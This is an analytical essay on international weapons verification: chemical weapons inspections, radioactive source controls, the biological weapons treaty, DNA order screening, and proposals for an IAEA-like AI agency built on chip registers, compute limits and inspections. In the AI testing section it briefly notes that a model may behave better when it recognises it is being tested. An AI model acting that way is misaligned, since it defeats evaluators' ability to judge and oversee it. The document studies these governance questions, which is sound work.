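Chemical weapons have the most complete inspection system of any kind of weapon, but they could not plausibly kill everyone. A nerve agent does not reproduce, and it disperses or breaks down, usually within hours and at most within weeks. In August 2013 the Syrian government fired at least ten rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin into Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. More than 1,400 people died, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. At that rate, killing everyone would take about 59 million rockets, each landing among people as crowded and unprotected as those in Ghouta.

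Older agents were much less deadly. Armies released more than 100,000 tonnes of them in the First World War and killed roughly 90,000 people, or over a tonne per death. The chemical weapons treaty does not limit the industrial gases that RAND called a true extinction threat, which would heat the planet rather than poison people.

Radiological weapons have the same limits as poison gas. A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and the material thins out as it spreads. In 1987 scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic, and people passed its glowing caesium around for days. It contaminated about 250 people and killed four.

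Chemical controls still provide evidence about how controls might work in biology, where the danger is greater. Chemical inspectors have to monitor a large commercial industry whose equipment and products mostly have peaceful uses, as any future biological inspectors would.

### Declarations, inspections and destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. A state that joins must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the parts of its civilian industry that handle certain chemicals. The treaty groups these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The first contains agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. The second contains chemicals that are useful for making weapons but have limited commercial uses, and the third contains those that industry makes in bulk.

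The ban covers more than the listed chemicals. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Chlorine is legal for purifying water but becomes a chemical weapon if someone drops a cylinder of it on a town. New poisons are therefore banned without an amendment to the treaty, but inspectors have to identify a chemical and also judge its purpose.

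The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check the declarations. At an industrial plant, they compare records with equipment, look for signs of undeclared agents and sometimes take samples. India (2025) told the other members that the OPCW had planned only 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from the 241 a year it used to carry out, and asked it to return to 241 in 2027. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so 241 visits a year would reach each one about once every 20 years on average. Inspectors go more often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

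Inspectors watch the destruction of weapons much more closely. They stay on site while a destruction plant is running, count the munitions going in and confirm that the agent has been burned or neutralised. The United States declared nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia roughly 40,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that day that no declared stockpile remained. According to OPCW figures, its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes.

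The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated a larger declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction than any other treaty. But the countries that owned these weapons had decided to give them up, which made the inspectors' job easier. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, and the July 2023 confirmation that stockpiles had been destroyed covered only what members had declared.

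### The inspection that nobody requests

The convention provides challenge inspections to look for undeclared weapons. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect a site in another member state at short notice. The accused state can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it cannot refuse the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its 41 member states vote to do so within 12 hours.

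In 2011 the agency practised the procedure, with Australia playing the accuser and Thailand the accused (OPCW, 2011). No country has ever requested a real inspection of this kind. In the treaty's first years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection.

A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it knows about a site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state moved its weapons the day before, that state can claim the inspection cleared it. It might also demand an inspection in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection despite these risks in April 2018, when they bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack on the town of Douma.

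A request would have tested the treaty and been easier to defend legally than air strikes, but it might not have uncovered much. A 2013 Executive Council decision had already allowed inspectors to visit Syrian sites that other members identified, and the Syrian government had still kept weapons hidden.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after the Ghouta attack and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014 to be destroyed elsewhere. Removing that much during a civil war was a considerable achievement. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants.

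President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons anyway (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" Syrian forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. It was the first time they had formally held a member responsible for using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did nothing, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, which they had never done to any member before.

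The inspectors had reported gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014 and listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions, but they could not find the missing weapons or force the government to hand them over. By May 2026 they had resolved seven of the 26 issues, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

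OPCW inspectors made much faster progress after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others were involved. From March 2025 the new government let inspectors into places that Assad had closed to them. They visited more than 20 sites, interviewed scientists from the old programme and found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including the type used at Ghouta.

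Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW had assigned blame. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Inspectors may be unable to reach some material, because 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the OPCW could account for them.

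The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 to reward its cooperation, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Two months earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had not completed any of the steps that members originally required. But members had changed the rule in November 2025 so that the council could consider partial progress. The change was probably sensible, because Syria's new government was helping to uncover weapons that it had not made. As in South Africa's nuclear disarmament, inspectors could establish most of the truth only when the government wanted them to.

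### Poisonings and unpaid dues

A state can also destroy its declared stockpile under verification and still keep a few grams for assassinations. In 2018, a year after Russia destroyed its last declared weapons, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died. Britain blames Russian agents. In November 2026 it accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and of using riot control agents, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, against Ukrainian troops. Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies the accusations.

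A shortage of money is a more immediate problem for the inspectors. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full dues (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). By October the United States had paid 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The remaining €13.6 million would account for about two thirds of the shortfall.

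The OPCW has used up an €8 million reserve. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that the agency's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, had asked every division to pause operational work from that date, including missions to Syria. Inspectors may therefore have to stop looking for Assad's chemical weapons for lack of money.

### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and companies use them to sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The IAEA ranks sources in five categories by how badly they could injure someone who handled them without protection. Its 2003 code of conduct asks each country to appoint a regulator, keep a register of sources in the two most dangerous categories and protect them from theft. It also asks countries to check, before exporting such a source, that the buyer's government can control it.

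More than 140 countries have told the IAEA that they intend to follow the voluntary code. The agency can send advisers to a country that invites them, but it has no right to inspect a hospital's caesium the way it inspects a reactor's plutonium.

Countries also voluntarily report lost, stolen and smuggled material to the agency's Incident and Trafficking Database. They reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025, of which 359 (about 11 a year) were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Another 24% had no clear motive, and the rest were probably unrelated to trafficking or malicious use. The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents for 2024, three of them likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

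The number of incidents reported to the IAEA rose to 236 in 2025, but the agency attributed the increase to late reports of earlier incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything that year. The other 111 may have had no incidents, or may not have noticed or reported them.

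The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, about 400 of them during transport. Nuclear Engineering International reported that nobody has recovered the material in more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240. Thieves often want the scrap metal and may not know what they have taken. The figures show that these sources are loosely controlled and that very few people have tried to make weapons from them. The surest protection is to use fewer sources. Some hospitals now treat blood with X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive material, instead of caesium machines.

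### A biological ban without inspectors

Like the chemical treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows peaceful work with the germs and toxins it covers. Nearly 190 countries have joined. They are supposed to report to one another each year on their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but only a little over half do, and nobody checks the reports.

A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation, so it did not go ahead. The procedure would be even less useful against a permanent member, which could veto any investigation, as the Soviet Union could have done to protect its secret programme.

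From 1995 to 2001, a group of member states negotiated a protocol to add verification. Under the draft, which ran to about 200 pages, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, an international body would have routinely visited some of them, and members could have requested investigations of suspicious sites or outbreaks.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and opposed further negotiation on the text. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but could expose its biodefence secrets and its drug companies' trade secrets. Several European allies thought an imperfect protocol would be better than none. American opposition was decisive, but Russia, China, Iran and others also objected to parts of the draft, and some of them wanted weaker Western export controls in return.

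### Why laboratories are hard to verify

The American objection had some technical basis. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium that enters a plant with the plutonium that leaves. This does not work for bacteria, because they multiply. With unlimited food, a single cell that divides every half hour could have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. A missing vial therefore matters as much as a missing barrel, and a laboratory could destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it later.

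Equipment provides few clues to a laboratory's purpose, because a vaccine company and a weapons programme can use the same fermenters, freezers and safety cabinets. Making a vaccine may require studying how the pathogen evades immunity, so vaccine research and weapons research sometimes differ only in what the scientists plan to do next.

Rare violations would also be hard to tell apart from false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that one of 10,000 laboratories is making weapons, and that an inspection raises suspicion at 90% of guilty laboratories and 1% of innocent ones. Inspecting all of them would wrongly flag about 100 innocent laboratories, and the chance that any given suspect was guilty would be below 1%. In practice, inspectors would use intelligence to visit the likeliest places first, which would make any suspect they found much more likely to be guilty.

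UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons in roughly this way in the 1990s. Iraq had signed the convention, and after the 1991 Gulf War it insisted that it had done only a little defensive research. The inspectors, who had the same sweeping access as their nuclear colleagues, questioned scientists and asked foreign companies for sales records. The records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could have used, and Iraq could not account for much of it.

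In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but it did not admit putting them in weapons until August, after the official who had overseen the programme defected. It had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and filled bombs and missile warheads. Iraq had disguised its main production site, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory, and inspectors visited it several times before they could prove what it was. They supervised its demolition in 1996.

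Iraq claimed to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, without witnesses. Inspectors could never confirm this, and their doubts helped the United States and Britain argue for war. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no biological stockpile. The episode weakens the claim that biological verification is impossible, since inspectors found a large hidden programme mainly by studying trade records and asking questions. But they needed four years, powers granted after Iraq's military defeat, and some luck. A programme that needed only a few litres of a contagious virus would have left far fewer purchase records.

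### The working group on strengthening the convention

Member states did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on it and six other topics. The others include scientific developments, help for poorer countries and measures to build confidence (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). The group's chair circulated a draft final report in October 2025, but members failed to agree on a final text that December. They made modest progress at a further session in February 2026.

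By the end of the ninth session in August, 93.5% of the text was highlighted in green, for agreed, or in yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group is probably further from success than that percentage suggests, because negotiators tend to leave the hardest sentences until last. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, for 7 to 11 December 2026.

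Agreement would create two standing bodies, one to review science and the other to coordinate assistance, and would settle what later talks on verification should cover, but it would not bring inspectors. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, called these bodies a first step towards proper institutions. He also warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks many countries would then refuse to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which would be a narrower basis for controls because it bans only the use of biological weapons.

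### Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group

Treaties bind governments, but a government may not notice what a company or a terrorist group is doing on its territory. In 2004, after the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a black market in nuclear technology, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540. It requires every country, including those that have not joined the treaties, to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also secure dangerous materials and control their export.

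A Security Council committee, with a group of up to nine experts, collects reports on how countries are carrying out the resolution and matches those that need help with those that offer it. Its current mandate runs until 2032. Almost every country has reported at least once. But the committee does not carry out inspections, and a country can have a good law that no official enforces. The resolution also leaves each country to decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective".

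The Australia Group, which now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, agrees on lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment whose export needs a government licence. It began in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly with materials from Western companies. If one member refuses a sale, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same one, so that a buyer can't just try the next country.

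The group has no treaty, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Its controls probably delay weapons programmes and raise their cost, and they also create the kind of purchase records that exposed Iraq's programme. The controls help less as more countries learn to make the equipment themselves. Some developing countries see the lists as an obstacle to legitimate trade in medicine and biotechnology. In August, the working group disagreed about restrictions on such transfers, among other subjects.

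### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist who needs a particular gene can now buy it from a company instead of taking it from a living organism. She sends the gene's sequence, the order of its chemical letters, and the company builds the DNA and posts it to her. Someone could misuse this service to obtain parts of a dangerous virus without getting into a laboratory that holds it.

Companies that screen their DNA orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software first compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a biologist decides whether the match is dangerous, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

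Many of the largest companies that sell synthetic DNA voluntarily screen orders as members of an industry consortium. At the end of 2025, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain required every seller to do so.

| Place | Rule | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline | Buyers with federal money; other customers could use any supplier |
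| European Union | In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory | Nobody, unless the European Parliament and member governments adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody is obliged to follow it |

Under voluntary rules, a company that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster than one that screens, and an attacker needs to find only one careless supplier. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and print DNA themselves, in which case no outside company checks the sequences unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine.

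Tests have found gaps even among companies that screen. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the DNA. The sales were legal, and turning the pieces into a virus takes the sort of laboratory skill that most novices in the 2025 trial lacked. But the result suggests that screening would have done little to stop someone who had that skill.

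In a second test, a team led by Microsoft scientists used AI to design altered versions of known protein toxins, and reported in 2025 that existing screening tools missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the companies behind the tools to improve detection. The updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is not known how many would have been toxic.

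Most screening checks for resemblance to something on a list. This protects reasonably well against someone trying to copy smallpox or the 1918 influenza. It would be weaker against a new pathogen that combined unfamiliar parts, the kind an extinction scenario would require. Even so, compulsory screening seems worthwhile because it would close the easiest route while placing little burden on honest scientists.

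### Effort compared with danger

The table compares the international arrangements. Staff and budget figures are approximate, and the IAEA's budget figure covers nuclear verification only.

| Arrangement | Staff | Yearly budget | Right to inspect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | 2,500 in the whole agency | €171 million | Declared nuclear material; wider access where states accept the Additional Protocol | Caught North Korea's false declaration; missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
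| Chemical Weapons Convention | 500 | €83 million, a quarter of it unpaid in 2026 | Declared sites; any site in a member state after a challenge | Verified destruction of 72,304 tonnes; could not stop Syria's attacks |
| Code of conduct on radioactive sources | No inspectors | Mostly national spending | None | 11 incidents a year probably linked to trafficking or malicious use |
| Resolution 1540 | Up to nine experts | Paid by the UN | None | Nearly every country has reported on its laws |
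| Biological Weapons Convention | Four | $2 million | None | Did not prevent the Soviet or Iraqi programmes |

The OPCW's budget is more than 40 times that of the Biological Weapons Convention, although engineered pathogens are the greater danger. Governments have mostly funded controls on weapons that inspectors can count or that armies have used. This makes some sense because chemical weapons killed thousands of people in Syria, while contagious engineered weapons have so far killed nobody.

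The comparison also leaves out national spending on vaccines, disease surveillance and laboratory security, which is much larger than any of these budgets. A budget of €83 million would not solve the biological convention's main problem, which is that its members have not agreed on what inspectors should be allowed to do. More money could still pay for staff to read the yearly reports and follow up on odd ones, and for a trained team ready to investigate a suspicious outbreak.

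Even well-funded inspection might not help much against a lone attacker. The astrophysicist Martin Rees says that a nuclear weapons programme can be detected, "but a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen", and he worries about how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance (Feder, 2026, in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*). He probably understates how hard it is to create one, given how often skilled and well-funded groups have failed. But inspectors could not visit every room where someone might keep a pathogen. Governments would have to rely more on controlling what people can order, and on routine sequencing that finds an unfamiliar infection early, whoever made it.

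## Proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

Some people think inspectors could monitor AI development in a way they cannot monitor biology, mainly because of the resources it requires. Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, whereas someone can grow a pathogen in a single room.

### From the Baruch Plan to OpenAI

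In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would dispose of them once the controls worked.

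The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The IAEA that followed is much weaker. It owns no mines or power stations, and it cannot forbid a country to build a reactor. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often want something closer to Baruch's authority. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need such a body for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. It would cover projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards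 and restrict how they released their models.

The search for a single global institution had faded by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), because AI raised too many kinds of problems and relations between the major powers were too difficult. The idea returned as models improved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building an agency in phases, beginning with information sharing between countries and adding trial inspections of data centres only in the fifth. In February 2026 Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

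Support also came from outside the industry. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had already learned to govern.

### What inspectors could check

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin with a register of chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the signatories would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a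 monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty would also limit training runs by the number of calculations they use:

calculations = number of chips × calculations per chip per second × seconds

Training runs above 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. An H100 chip running at about half its top speed does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The table gives rough figures for a three-month run, assuming each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

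| Calculations | H100 chips needed | Cost of the chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval needed above this) | 2 | $60,000 | 3 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ (illegal above this) | 130 | $4 million | 180 kilowatts |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | $400 million | 18 megawatts |

The largest training run would use as much power as about 15,000 American homes, which is hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared data centres with satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, social media posts and inspections of suspicious sites. But a run at the treaty's legal limit would fit into an ordinary office building, so inspectors would depend mainly on the register to find it. Even the 16 chips that anyone could keep would do enough computation to pass the threshold for approval in about a week and the threshold for the ban in two years.

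At declared data centres, inspectors could use several methods from nuclear inspections. They could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, and monitor everything that goes in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates monitoring entrances as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras and the START nuclear treaty set a precedent. Inspectors would probably have to install their own cameras, pointed at the chips.

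Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because from outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one running an existing model for customers. Scher and colleagues propose putting tamper-resistant devices on the chips to distinguish the two uses. These devices still need development, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds that inspectors could question employees, and compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to taking off from an airport without air traffic control noticing.

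Finally, an agency could test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do this through voluntary agreements with the main developers. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) asks why only two countries should have this assurance when the UN could provide it to the other 191. But a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. An agency would also have to check models that companies use only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

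### What would escape inspection

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures put the reduction at a factor of about three a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. An agency would have to keep lowering its limits, and each reduction would bring smaller and less visible groups of chips under the rules.

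Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the most intrusive part of their treaty. It is also the hardest to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea without leaving a physical trace. They acknowledge that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course creates more.

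Inspectors could not recall models that developers have already published. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations to train, and anyone can download them. The treaty would stop people from training new models with that much computation, but copies of these two would remain on computers around the world. Running or modifying a copy takes far less computation than training the original did.

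### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. They also pass through a supply chain with only a few chokepoints, as noted on the blog Continuations. But a register of chips would have to be nearly complete. If it missed 1% of a million H100s, the owners of those 10,000 chips could do about three quarters of a 10²⁶-operation training run in three months.

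Physical evidence is weaker for AI than for nuclear programmes. A large data centre may be easier to find than a small enrichment plant, because it gives off heat and needs a power line. But enrichment leaves particles that show what a plant has made, and a finished AI model leaves nothing comparable. The model is a file that someone could copy out of a monitored building through the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that monitoring network traffic may be desirable for this reason.

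Defining a violation is much harder. The IAEA can say how much plutonium might be enough for a first bomb, and that amount does not shrink every year. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they set their limits cautiously low. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Even with an exact count of the chips, inspectors could disagree about whether a model was dangerous.

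AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology did. The IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would not have a similar agreement until 2040. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until that year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), while Altman told the New Delhi summit that early versions might be only a couple of years away. If he is right, an AI agency would need to set its inspection rules much faster than the IAEA did.

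Private ownership adds a difficulty, because companies would have to let foreign inspectors near valuable trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting inspections to the largest groups of chips, partly to protect those secrets. The difficulty is probably manageable, since chemical companies already accept inspectors under an international treaty. Some AI companies may want a check on their rivals. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as saying that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

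### What countries would gain from accepting inspections

Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for help with reactors, medicine and farming. An AI agency could offer poorer countries chips, models or training. Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives. The agency would have less to offer the United States and China, which already have the technology and would give up the chance to win a race.

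Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to explain why fear of a disaster may not be enough to stop that race. In a simplified version, the first country to deploy a very powerful AI gets a payoff V and the second gets S. Deployment has a probability q of ending in a catastrophe, which lowers every country's payoff by D.

- Expected result of going first: (1 − q)V − qD
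- Expected result if the rival goes first: (1 − q)S − qD
- Advantage of going first: (1 − q)(V − S)

The harm from the catastrophe, D, disappears from the last line because a country suffers it no matter who deploys. Each country does better by going first as long as V is greater than S, however large D is. If the countries agreed to share the prize equally, the advantage of going first would fall to zero.

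The argument assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan cites another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which each country can still choose restraint before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Inspectors could help by giving each side evidence that the other is holding back. But Tan warns that verification may make the final stage less stable, when one side is close enough to abandon restraint and be the first to deploy. The benefit offered in return for inspection would then have to include a share of the eventual earnings from advanced AI, much more than the IAEA has ever had to provide.

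### Enforcement

An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would share the IAEA's worst problem, because the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions. But it might have another way to enforce its rules. Robert Trager (2026), writing in Foreign Affairs, points out that chip production depends on Dutch lithography machines, German optical equipment, South Korean memory and materials from Japan and Taiwan. Those governments could refuse to supply a country that broke the rules. Nuclear suppliers coordinate their exports too, but a country with its own uranium needs them less.

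This makes enforcement easier against most countries, though perhaps not against China, which has less to lose by refusing inspectors if it can't buy the best chips anyway. The United States already limits the chips that China can buy, and it tightened the limits again on 16 November. China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it developed its own, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

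Scher and colleagues propose imposing sanctions and visa bans on countries that refuse to cooperate, and disrupting dangerous projects if necessary. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites show one drawback of using force, since inspectors lost track of the uranium they had been measuring.

### Bans and standards instead of an inspectorate

Some campaigners want a treaty that bans superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that testing superintelligence before release cannot make it safe, because it would pursue its own objectives and nobody knows how to control it. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning. A ban would be simpler than requiring inspectors to judge each model's safety, but it would need just as much verification. Without inspectors,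 a government would have little more assurance that other countries were complying than it gets from the Biological Weapons Convention.

Countries would also have to act together. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They accept that no government has the political will for their treaty today, and propose reaching it in stages.

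Trager doubts that the United States and China will soon agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international body that would set safety standards without sending inspectors into companies. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with a short paragraph in a summit declaration and needed no treaty. The FATF assesses whether a country's laws and regulators are good enough, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks avoid the blacklisted countries because mishandling a risky customer could bring huge fines and cut a bank off from dollar payments. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

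An AI body could work the same way. Its standards might require independent tests of models, ban developing models that pose serious biological risks, and allow AI to build its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would certify countries whose laws met the standards, and members would trade chips, cloud computing and AI services only with those countries. Trager thinks governments could set it up within months. It could also update its rules quickly, as the FATF did within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

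Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model than nuclear energy for governing AI, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world.

The weakness of this design is that a government can pass a good law and not enforce it. Reading California's statutes would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing in July. Trager would therefore also collect data from cloud companies and arrange for leading developers to share information. Blacklisting would work best against small countries. Nobody knows whether it would influence the United States or China, though Trager expects both to join if their trading partners do. For the next few years, his plan still looks more achievable than an inspectorate, and it could create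 the definitions and records that inspectors would later need.

AI executives have proposed their own designs, with the United States in charge. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory outside testing modelled on aviation safety, with legal power to block a release, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that supervises American brokerage firms (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Hassabis also suggested to the G7 that the body work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls the offer self-serving but useful. Hassabis's proposal would leave out China, which an agreement on the pace of AI development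 would have to include.

National institutes can test models without waiting for a treaty, and their governments can act quickly. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone. About two weeks later the government allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use the strongest one. The episode shows that one government can stop a model within its own jurisdiction. The White House made both decisions, which is why other countries might want a say.

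### The case against any global agency

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. He is right about published models and algorithms. The largest training runs are easier to control because they still need thousands of traceable chips, but controlling them will become harder if the computing power required keeps falling.

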